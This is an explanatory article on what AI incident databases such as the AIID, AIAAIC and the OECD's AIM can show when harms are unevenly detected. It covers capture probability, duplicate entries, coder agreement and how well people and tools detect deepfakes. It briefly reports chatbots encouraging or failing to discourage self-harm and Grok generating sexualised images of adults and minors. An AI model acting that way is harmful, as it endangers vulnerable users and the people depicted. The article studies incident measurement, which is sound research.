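# What AI incident databases can and cannot tell us when harms are unevenly detected

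## What AI incident databases record and how an event gets in

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which, by someone's account, an AI system contributed to harm. An AI incident database is a public collection of records, called entries, of such events. The incidents that *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists as new include a robotaxi that reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, a phone scam in which criminals reportedly cloned a daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping, and a law firm's bankruptcy motion that reportedly contained AI-generated errors.

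The software researcher Sean McGregor launched the AI Incident Database, one of the first collections of its kind, and modeled it on the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident database and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number. McGregor (2020) explained in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that the purpose was to keep companies from repeating each other's mistakes. A product manager planning a recommender system for children, for example, could search the database and learn that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos. One well-documented case is enough for that purpose. McGregor also hoped that researchers would follow the rate of incidents over time in areas such as policing, where a search then returned 14 incidents. Following a rate is harder because it depends on how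 many policing incidents never reached the database.

For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI risk in government, industry, universities and civil society. The interviewees consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe.

### The three general databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, by the database's two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played an important part. As a working test, the editors exclude an event if the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way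 without the system. Near harm means that something outside the system averted the damage. For example, an event is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a flailing robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The definition includes the word "alleged" because the editors record publicly documented allegations and do not rule on whether each one is true.

Anyone can submit a published source to the AIID. An editor then adds it to an existing entry if the event is already in the database, or gives the event a new number if it is not. In practice, the editors find most of the incidents themselves. By July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *About* page credited Atherton alone with 902 new incidents, more than half of all the incidents in the database, and anonymous submitters with 156. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of that month, after 148 additions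 in three months. The number of live entries can be slightly lower because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) grew out of a list that Charlie Pownall, a reputation-management specialist, kept online. AIAAIC describes it as an independent, open initiative in the public interest, and members of the public can submit incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event, such as a crisis or a loss, that becomes public and causes or might cause harm. This is broader than the AIID's rule because it covers algorithms and automation that few engineers would call AI, and includes potential harm without requiring a near miss. The definition also requires publicity, so an event that stays private does not count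 as an incident.

The expert group on AI incidents at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) develops the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of laws that protect basic, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. AIM also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to such harm.

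Software selects AIM's entries. Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event", and AIM takes the events with an AI-related tag, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the majority label among the articles overrides the event's label. Finally, the software compares each new summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and a model either merges them or keeps them separate. The pipeline gathers articles for four days after an event, so later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event.

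The total on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) can fall as well as rise. It was about 17,629 incidents and hazards on 15 September 2026 and about 17,048 three days later. The OECD is re-annotating older entries, which may explain the drop. By 12 November the total had risen to about 18,935, a net gain of about 34 entries a day since 18 September. The AIID added fewer than two a day between May and July.

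AIM is nearly twelve times the size of the AIID, though both cover the whole world and draw mainly on published reports. Much of the gap comes from their different rules for what to include. In November AIM included as a hazard a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI may eliminate 800,000 jobs there over fifteen years. Atherton and McGregor exclude forecasts. In September AIM listed as an incident a demonstration by researchers that AI tools could match voters in the US state of Georgia to their ballots. Under the AIID's rules, a demonstration without a real attack would normally be an "issue", which the editors keep separate from incidents.

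### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Someone must detect a harm before it can become an entry in an incident database. When a company's screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant sees only an ordinary rejection letter. Companies also miss problems in systems they monitor closely. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. A harm that affects many people slightly may leave no sign in a provider's logs, and detection then depends entirely on the people affected.

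Next, someone must attribute the harm to AI. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment may blame a recruiter, unaware that software ranked the applications. The AIID's editors require a source that establishes that AI was involved, even if the source doesn't identify the model.

Somebody then has to record the harm in a complaint, bug report, police file or lawsuit. Many harms go unrecorded when reporting is voluntary. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how other sectors collect incidents and found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

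A record also has to become public, and a legal duty to report does not guarantee that it will. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but it does not require those authorities to pool or publish the reports. California's law on the most advanced AI models has no public disclosure requirement either. A company can therefore comply fully without producing any public information for the databases to record.

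Even after an incident is publicly reported, it enters a database only if an editor sees the report. After noticing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for older cases that the AIID had missed. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July came from Kosovo. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

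Finally, an event must fit the database's scope. Two years after the AIID's launch, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, described a backlog of submissions that did not meet the definition of an incident, which requires a specific event. The current rules still exclude most aggregate findings. For example, one applicant's documented rejection by a hiring tool can count as an incident, but a study showing that the tool disadvantages thousands of unnamed applicants may count as an issue instead.

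Losses at the filters multiply. If each filter lets through 70% of the events that reach it, the share that survives all six is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.118,

or about 12%. At 90% per filter, nearly half the events still disappear. One bad filter can do most of the damage: with five at 70% and one at 10%, fewer than 2% get through. These percentages are illustrations, and the real ones differ from harm to harm. The arithmetic does not need the filters to be independent of one another, so long as each percentage refers to the events that passed the filters before it. In practice they often are linked. A reporter who investigates a hiring tool may detect the harm, trace it to software, document it and publish it in a single article, which carries the case past four filters together.

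### What a count is made of

The chance that an incident that happened ends up in a given database is its capture probability, and it is the product of the six pass rates. Two other quantities go into a count. Exposure is the amount of AI use in which the harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw incident counts mix all three, which gives the identity:

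expected entries = exposure × harm rate × capture probability

The value is called "expected" because the actual number in any year will vary around it by chance. The identity also assumes one entry per captured incident, so it does not hold exactly when the database contains duplicate or composite entries.

Suppose a chatbot causes a certain harm once in every 10,000 conversations. Over 10 million conversations it causes 1,000 harms, and if the database captures 5% of them, it gains 50 entries. Now suppose a delivery robot causes harm once in every 10,000 trips. Over 1 million trips it causes 100 harms, and if the database captures 50% of them, it also gains 50 entries. The two systems have the same number of entries and the same harm rate, but the chatbot caused ten times as many harms. The entry count alone cannot reveal that difference, because a large total with poor capture can produce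 the same count as a small total with good capture.

The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. Suppose the 1,000 chatbot harms fall to 500 the next year because the developer fixes part of the problem. In the same year, a famous lawsuit sends reporters looking for similar cases, and the share of harms recorded rises from 5% to 15%. Expected entries would rise from 50 to 75, a 50% increase, even though harms had halved.

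Epidemiologists have long worked with records like these. An infected person may feel well, stay at home, see a doctor who orders no test, or test positive at a clinic that never files a report, so health agencies do not expect recorded cases to match the number of infections in the population. Mengesha and colleagues quote the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as saying that "the art of epidemiologic reasoning is to draw sensible conclusions from imperfect data". Public health has standard terms for the ways a surveillance system can be imperfect, and these terms also apply to AI incidents.

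Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system captures. For an incident database, this is the capture probability averaged over all the incidents that happened. Positive predictive value is the share of recorded cases that meet the case definition, the written rule for which events count. Representativeness is how closely the recorded cases resemble all cases in kind, place, time and the people affected.

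Computer scientists call the first two recall and precision, and the OECD's *Event Registry data* gives them as 90% and 89% for the software that selected AIM's entries before November 2024. The test used sentences from news articles, so a recall of 90% means that the software recognised nine in ten of the incident sentences it was given. It does not account for harms that no newspaper reported. The precision figure is also hard to apply to the current pipeline, because precision drops when true cases are rare. About 72% of the test sentences described real incidents, whereas the current pipeline keeps only a few of every hundred AI-related news events. For example, if 10 of 1,000 news events are incidents, software that catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will find 9 incidents and add about 10 false ones, so its precision will be below one half.

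A database could score high on both measures and still be unrepresentative. If it recorded half of all incidents, it could still badly mislead its users if that half consisted of car crashes and the missing half of wrongly refused benefits. Mengesha and colleagues judge that databases built on news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harms that are chronic or spread across many people.

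## Deciding what counts as one incident

An incident database can contain several entries about the same harm, or a single entry that covers thousands of harms. A count therefore has no clear meaning until the person counting has chosen a unit.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. The AI Incident Database (AIID) records the whole affair as one entry, Incident 101, so a count of entries gives it the same weight as a single car crash. It would be just as defensible to count each accused family or each child taken into care, and the total would be far larger. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which reviews more than 750 of the database's incidents,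 describes this tension between recording one umbrella event and recording a separate incident for each family.

### One harm, several entries

News coverage of a serious harm can go on for years. A death may appear first in a local report, then in coverage of a lawsuit, and later in articles about a wider trend. The OECD warns that AIM's four-day limit on gathering articles can turn later coverage into separate entries. The software's check for similar summaries may not catch these duplicates, because a summary of a lawsuit may not look much like a summary of the death behind it. Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in AIM than in the AIID.

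The AIID's editors avoid most of this splitting. They call each source document, such as a news article or court filing, a report. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, they add a later lawsuit, recall or apology to the existing incident as another report. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used an October 2024 copy of the database that held 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, so counting reports would have overstated the number of incidents nearly fivefold.

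Editors match reports to incidents by hand, which Russo and colleagues say may introduce inconsistencies. They trained software to rank existing incidents by similarity to a new report. The correct incident was among the top three for 98% of reports when the software used the title and text, and for 77% when it used only the title. However, every report in the test belonged to an existing incident, so the test did not cover deciding whether a report describes a new one.

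Some double counting in the AIID is deliberate. Atherton and McGregor allow one entry for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single event within it, if that event is useful to look up separately and has, for example, its own victim or consequence. Editors link the two entries as related, but a simple count includes the smaller event twice. The editors don't create an entry for every post, image or target in a campaign.

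### Many harms, one entry

A system that fails once will often fail again in the same way. McGregor and colleagues considered what would happen if someone reported every error by the facial recognition systems at Israeli checkpoints in the Palestinian territories. Writing an entry for each misidentified Palestinian would quickly overwhelm the editors. They proposed collecting such repeats under the original incident as "variants", further incidents with the same system, the same causes and similar harms. Variants do not add to the number of top-level incidents. They are numbered under the original, so the third variant of incident 50 would be AIID:50.3.

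Editors can open a new incident for a repeat, rather than treat it as a variant, if merging would hide a distinct actor, place or official response. Paeth and colleagues note that the AIID has several entries for crashes of the same models of self-driving vehicle. A single entry covers gender bias in Google Translate, which could affect anyone who uses the service. Comparing the two counts would make the cars look worse, partly because individual crashes are easier to tell apart than individual biased translations.

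Other entries are composites that combine many harms because their sources do. Incident 711, for example, records a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Such reports often lack the details an editor would need to give each crash its own entry.

### Chatbots and self-harm: 12 entries or 110,025 harms

Mengesha and colleagues ran into both problems when they tried to estimate how many conversations there had been in which a user in the United States sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AIID for matching entries and estimate how many harms each one represented.

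It found 12 entries for 2025, representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Six entries described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The OpenAI statement and the assessment of characters accounted for nearly all of the estimated harms.

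The same search in AIM returned 77 entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composites by hand, three individual cases remained, involving four harms in total.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms that the model assigned to those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
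| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

The same question thus gives growth estimates ranging from threefold to 55,000-fold across two databases. Even the smaller figures are weak evidence of a trend, because the AIID search found only two full matches for 2024, and the search program is designed to report no trend if either period has fewer than three.

The 110,025 figure also mixes units. OpenAI's statement was about users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, many of whom may have received a good answer. The entries about deaths, by contrast, may undercount harmful conversations, because each records one death even if the person had many such conversations.

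Mengesha and colleagues use the database figures as a lower bound, meaning the true total cannot be smaller. They argue that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That is plausible for harmful conversations, which they estimate in the millions from company data. But it would be wrong to treat AIM's 77 entries as a lower bound on deaths and injuries, since the cleaned records support only four.

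### Merging three databases into one list

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, needed a single list of incidents to compare with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. In September 2026 they took the records of the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM and merged them in five steps:

1. They joined records that shared an AIID number or the web address of an article.
2. For AIM events that the other two databases did not cover, a language model read the summary and kept the event only if harm had occurred and an AI system had played a part in it.
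3. Software grouped records into candidate clusters if their dates were within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries used similar words.
4. A language model divided each cluster into incidents. It joined records about the same occurrence, the same continuous episode or a response to either. It kept trend pieces separate, as well as similar harms by different actors.
5. The model was not allowed to merge two records from the AIID or AIAAIC during step 4, because human editors had curated them. It judged these records in pairs instead. Two further runs, without access to the original verdict, rechecked every pair that the model had called the same, and the majority decided.

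The result was 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872, and the other 6,129 came from AIM. AIM's website listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards that month, nearly three times as many. Duplicates explain only part of the difference, because the researchers also removed hazards and stories without harm, and merged some AIM records into incidents from the other two databases.

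Allmendinger and colleagues instructed the model to keep records separate in uncertain cases, explaining in the prompt that "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This makes sense for their study, since they could not compare an erased incident with any company's filings. But the rule inflates the count for anyone who wants to know the total number of incidents.

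Duplicates are also likely to over-represent the harms that journalists already cover best, because a famous case with years of coverage has more chances to appear twice than a harm that one newspaper reported once. The 45-day limit probably adds to this. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the database date and when the harm began, the database date was a median of 117 days later. If the AIID dates an incident by the event and AIM dates it by a much later article, the two records may never enter the same cluster. Missed matches would also inflate any estimate of unrecorded incidents that relies on the overlap between databases.

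An analyst who needs a total could group the cases twice, keeping uncertain ones separate the first time and joining them the second, and publish both results. The difference would show how much the total depends on how uncertain cases are grouped. Neither total would show how many people were harmed, because Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuous episode as one incident however many victims it has.

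### Turning a vague claim into a countable question

Many of these problems are easier to handle if the analyst writes a case definition before opening the database. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT, which stands for subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), risk event (the harm to be counted) and timeframe (the period of observation). Together they form a question: among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?

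In SORT form, the claim that "chatbots are driving more teenagers to harm themselves" could become this question: among people aged 13 to 17 in the United States who discuss suicide or self-harm with an AI chatbot, how many injure or kill themselves per calendar year, in cases where a published source says the chatbot contributed?

This version excludes much of what the AIID search returned. It leaves out the safety tests because no teenager took part in them, and the psychologists' warning and OpenAI's statement because neither describes an injury to a particular person. It also leaves out cases involving adults. A lawsuit filed in 2025 over a death in 2024 counts towards 2024. Someone more interested in how chatbots behave could choose conversations as the subject, as Mengesha and colleagues did, and would get a different and equally valid count.

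A definition can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues call an entry a partial match if it fits some parts of the question but not others, such as an adult's suicide when the question is about teenagers. An analyst who finds many partial matches and few full ones may need to widen the question.

Even with SORT, the analyst still needs rules for duplicates, composites and harms without a known date. AIID editors who cannot establish when a harm occurred may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation instead. A count by year can then show a harm from 2023 as new in 2025.

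### Hard cases and disagreement between coders

Some events are hard to count under any definition of an incident. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly when the faulty algorithm began to affect Dutch benefits decisions, or when the harm to the families ended. Disinformation campaigns change over time and spread across countries, and journalists often describe them as one long story without the details an editor would need to separate the events. Causation is also uncertain, because no document can fully establish what would have happened without the AI system.

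Harms to society raise a different problem because they may have no identifiable victim. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues explained in 2024 that the AIID indexed such cases as incidents. Under Atherton and McGregor's current rules, such a finding may be classed as an issue instead. Similar evidence could therefore add to the incident count in an earlier year but not in a later one.

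Even with a written definition, two people who read the same entries will classify some of them differently. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders read the same 100 entries and each marks 20 as matches. Both mark 15 of the same entries, and each marks five that the other rejects. Both reject the remaining 75, so they agree on 90 entries in all. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of entries, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Both coders report 20 matches, which hides the disagreement. The count is 15 if a match requires both coders to accept it, and 25 if it requires only one.

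Real coders do about as well or somewhat worse. When Mengesha and colleagues asked people to decide which entries matched a question, the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. Their language model agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.69 on the vehicle question and 0.81 on the chatbot question. With only three human raters on one question and four on the other, this is a basic check, not proof that the model is as reliable as a person.

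Allmendinger and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.92 between a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a human coder on 100 incidents. That figure measures agreement on the labels the model gave to incidents, such as the type of risk. It does not measure whether the model grouped the right records together beforehand.

Agreement also depends on what the coders have to judge. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from AIM. Two coders' agreement on a sample of 150, measured by a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure behind it. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. The coders often disagreed about whether someone had used a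 system improperly or maliciously.

The coders also flagged cases in which the reports did not confirm that the harm had fully occurred. Agreement on these flags was only moderate (kappa = 0.58). A total that includes the flagged cases therefore depends partly on who did the coding, and readers need to see the total with and without them.

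## Which harms are noticed and recognised as AI: media type and visibility

How likely people are to notice a harm and connect it with AI depends on the form of the AI's output. Anyone can view or replay a public deepfake, an image or recording that AI has generated or altered to seem real. A phone call using a cloned voice reaches one listener and may leave no recording. A rejected loan applicant may never learn that a model made the decision.

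| Form | Who could notice the harm | What trace remains | What could show that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A reader who checks a fact or reference | The document | Invented references, or the writer's admission |
| Still images | Viewers and the person shown | Copies, often compressed | The original photo, a watermark or a detection tool |
| Audio | Sometimes only one listener | Often nothing after a phone call | A recording, or the real speaker's denial |
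| Video | Viewers and the person shown | Copies, often compressed | The original footage, a watermark or a detection tool |
| Automated decisions | Often nobody outside the organisation | Internal records | Disclosure, an audit or a lawsuit |

Readers often recognise AI-written text by mistakes they can check. Atherton lists 108 incidents that the AIID added between November 2025 and January 2026. They include two Springer Nature books that reportedly cited nonexistent works, and a US immigration agent's use-of-force account that bodycam footage reportedly contradicted. Readers can't recognise AI-written text this way when it is accurate or when nobody can check its errors.

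Fraud victims know they have lost money, but not always whether the criminals used AI. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures from the FBI's complaint centre, which received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. About 4,400 (6%) mentioned AI, but about 85% concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The share that involved AI could lie almost anywhere between 6% and 85%.

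People notice automated decisions when the result is dramatic and easy to check. Jiao and colleagues describe a weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student. Anyone who looked in the bag could see the error, and the school knew that its detector had raised the alarm. Someone arrested after a false facial-recognition match also knows there has been a mistake, but may not know that software caused it. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented only 10 such arrests in the United States by the end of 2024. Mengesha and colleagues think this is probably an undercount because each case had to reach a court or the press.

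### How well people recognise synthetic media

Researchers usually test recognition by giving people a mix of real and synthetic items and asking which are which. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images.

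*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) identifies nine earlier studies that measured how accurately people tell real faces from fake ones. In many of them, untrained people did about as well as chance on high-quality fakes. Help improves accuracy somewhat. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve people's performance.

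Results for voices vary widely. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a study in which 529 English- and Mandarin-speaking listeners classified 73% of recordings correctly. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners who heard a real voice and its clone thought they belonged to the same person in about four cases out of five. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognised only about three in five of the clones. Both judgements matter in a scam call. Clones can mislead listeners in this way without sounding more human than real people. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones sounded realistic but no more real than human recordings.

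Accuracy was lowest in the study closest to a real scam. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 short scam calls, half of them synthetic, and only 37.5% of their answers were right. Most listeners took six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. But the study used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general. The human speakers also read out scripted pauses and "uhs", which may have made them sound artificial.

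In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants missed 108 of 390 deepfake videos (28%) and called 82 of 390 real videos fake (21%). Their confidence differed little between real and fake videos, despite the higher error rate on deepfakes. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found in five experiments with 2,215 participants that people had more trouble recognising a deepfake with a synthetic voice than the same deepfake with a voice actor.

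Text has fewer cues that help people identify fakes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research in which people identified fakes better with sound and picture together than with text alone. It also cites a study of political videos in which participants did only slightly better than chance, even after a warning or with an incentive to be accurate.

These studies do not support a firm ranking of media. Accuracy for voices alone ranges from 37.5% to 73%. That spread is much wider than the nine-point gap between images and audio in the combined results of Diel and colleagues. The quality of the fakes and the design of the test seem to matter at least as much as the medium.

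People's accuracy in laboratory tests also differs from the chance that somebody notices a fake in daily life. Participants know that some items may be fake, whereas a parent who answers a call from a cloned voice of their child is not looking for one. But the parent can ring the child back, and a minister can deny having endorsed an investment. These checks don't depend on how good the fake is, but they do require someone who knows the truth and has a reason to say so. A fake of a public figure is therefore much easier to expose than a fake of an invented stranger.

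### Detection tools outside the laboratory

Software could in principle detect fakes that people miss. Developers often measure a detection tool by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen authentic item. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos that had circulated on social media. The best tools from universities and governments reached an AUC of 74.78% on images and 73.67% on videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones but still struggled, especially with video. Most of the material had low resolution, probably because platforms compress uploads, and this can hide the patterns that detectors learned in the laboratory. Journalists or fact-checkers had already verified every item, so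 the test did not include fakes that nobody had questioned, which may be the hardest to detect.

Detectors show a similar drop on other material from social media. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a test on deepfakes collected in 2024, in which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC. With a loss that large, a detector that was nearly perfect in the laboratory would do about as well as guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

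A single accuracy figure can also obscure whether a tool misses fakes or wrongly flags authentic images. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 tools on 100 images chosen for their difficulty, 79 synthetic and 21 authentic. Neural Defend, the best of them, missed about 1% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 authentic images. TruthScan flagged no authentic images but missed 65% of the fakes. A general-purpose model from the Chinese company Zhipu labelled all 21 authentic images fake. Its accuracy was still 71% because most of the images were fake, and labelling every image fake would have scored 79%.

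Twenty-one authentic images are too few to show that a tool rarely raises false alarms. A tool that wrongly flags 13% of authentic images would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 21 right. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore present their figures as a stress test, not as estimates of accuracy in ordinary use.

Studies disagree about whether people or machines are better at spotting deepfakes. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites evidence that people perform considerably worse than specialised tools. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports that people did better than machines on a set of videos, with an AUC of 93.1%. The researchers averaged many viewers' ratings of each video, which cancels out individual mistakes and may partly explain the result. Even so, the viewers caught only 71% of the fakes, and a victim usually has to judge alone.

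Watermarks and signed records of a file's origin, when present, can show without guesswork that AI made an image. Google's SynthID, for example, hides a signal in an image when a generator creates it. But these methods depend on companies choosing to use them. Booth (2026) noted in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the popular image generator Midjourney did not support Content Credentials, the main industry standard. An image with neither a watermark nor a signed record may therefore still be AI-generated.

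### Authentic material that people call AI-made

Wrongly attributing an event to AI can put it into a database where it does not belong. Lin and colleagues' collection includes authentic images that people had claimed were deepfakes. An accusation of AI use can also do harm itself. One entry on Atherton's list concerns a student in India who reportedly died by suicide after a school accused the student of cheating with AI.

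When fakes are rare, a smaller share of the items labelled "fake" really are synthetic. This share, the positive predictive value, also falls for AIM's software when few news events are incidents. Suppose people judge 10,000 videos at the rates from *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, recognising 72% of fakes and wrongly labelling 21% of authentic videos as fake.

| | Half the videos are synthetic | One in 100 is synthetic |
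|---|---|---|
| Synthetic videos | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correctly labelled fake | 3,600 | 72 |
| Authentic videos | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly labelled fake | 1,050 | 2,079 |
| Positive predictive value | 3,600 / 4,650 = 77% | 72 / 2,151 = 3% |

The viewers are equally skilled in both columns, but in the second, 97% of the videos they call fake are authentic. The calculation assumes that error rates stay the same when fakes become rarer. Groh and colleagues provide some support for this assumption, as they found that the proportion of fakes had no significant effect on how well people told real from fake. Neural Defend's tool is a better detector, but with its error rates the positive predictive value in the second column would still be only about 7%, because it would wrongly flag around 1,400 authentic videos.

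Journalists investigate videos that already look suspicious, and they can find the original footage or call the person shown. Their situation is probably closer to the first column, and the extra checks should improve on it. But where a report rests only on how a video looks, a sizeable minority of "deepfakes" may be authentic. The AIID's editors partly protect readers from this error by writing "purported deepfake" in many titles, but anyone who counts those titles as confirmed uses of AI ignores that caution.

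### Deepfakes in half of the entries

Researchers at the cybersecurity news site Cybernews sorted the AIID's 346 entries for 2025 by type. According to TechRound, 179 of the entries, or 52%, involved deepfakes. Of the 132 entries about fraud, 107 involved deepfakes. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify AIID entries, systems for generating video, voices or images similarly account for around half of reported incidents.

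The share of incidents that involve deepfakes depends on how the coder defines "deepfake". The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) put it at almost a third of the incidents reported annually since 2023. The difference could reflect real growth during 2025, but a change of definition can produce a difference just as large. Of the 108 titles on Atherton's list, 38 (35%) contain the word "deepfake". About 25 more don't use the word but describe AI-generated or AI-altered images, video or voices, such as fake nude pictures of schoolgirls or a cloned voice in a scam. Including them raises the share to about 58%.

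Under either definition, the share of entries does not measure the share of harm. Suppose that deepfakes and automated decisions each cause 1,000 equally serious harms in a year. If 10% of the harms from deepfakes and 0.5% of those from automated decisions are recorded in the database, it will have 100 new entries about deepfakes and 5 about automated decisions. Deepfakes would then make up about 95% of these entries but only half of the harm.

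The Cybernews figure is 179 deepfake entries and 167 others, a ratio of 1.07. Dividing that ratio by the chance of a deepfake harm being recorded, relative to the chance for other harms, gives the ratio of actual harms.

| Chance that a deepfake harm becomes an entry, compared with other harms | Deepfake share of all harms |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 52% |
| 5 times as likely | 18% |
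| 20 times as likely | 5% |

Nobody has measured how likely one kind of harm is to be recorded compared with another, so the entries fit every row. The list of new incidents gives some reason to suspect that automated decisions are badly under-recorded. None of its 108 titles is about a refused loan, insurance claim, tenancy or welfare benefit. One is about applicant screening, by a tool at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement that allegedly sent inexperienced recruits into inadequate training.

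But the AIID may under-record deepfakes as well. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026. The AIID has a single entry for Grok producing such images of adults and minors. Deepfakes could make up far more than half of the harm if it were measured in images or victims.

The entries are even less informative about whose AI was responsible. Voice&Data reports that most of the 2025 entries did not specify an AI system. Among those that did, ChatGPT appeared in 35, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. Chatbots are easier to identify because users know which one they were using, whereas fraud victims rarely know which program cloned a voice. Atherton told Booth that reports of scams circulating on Facebook or Instagram implicate their owner, Meta, without identifying the tools used to make the scams. Ranking companies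 by number of entries therefore favours developers whose products cannot be identified from their output.

### Harms that never become an event

Some harms never produce an event that anyone could notice. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and nobody has identified the pattern by the time the lender replaces the model.

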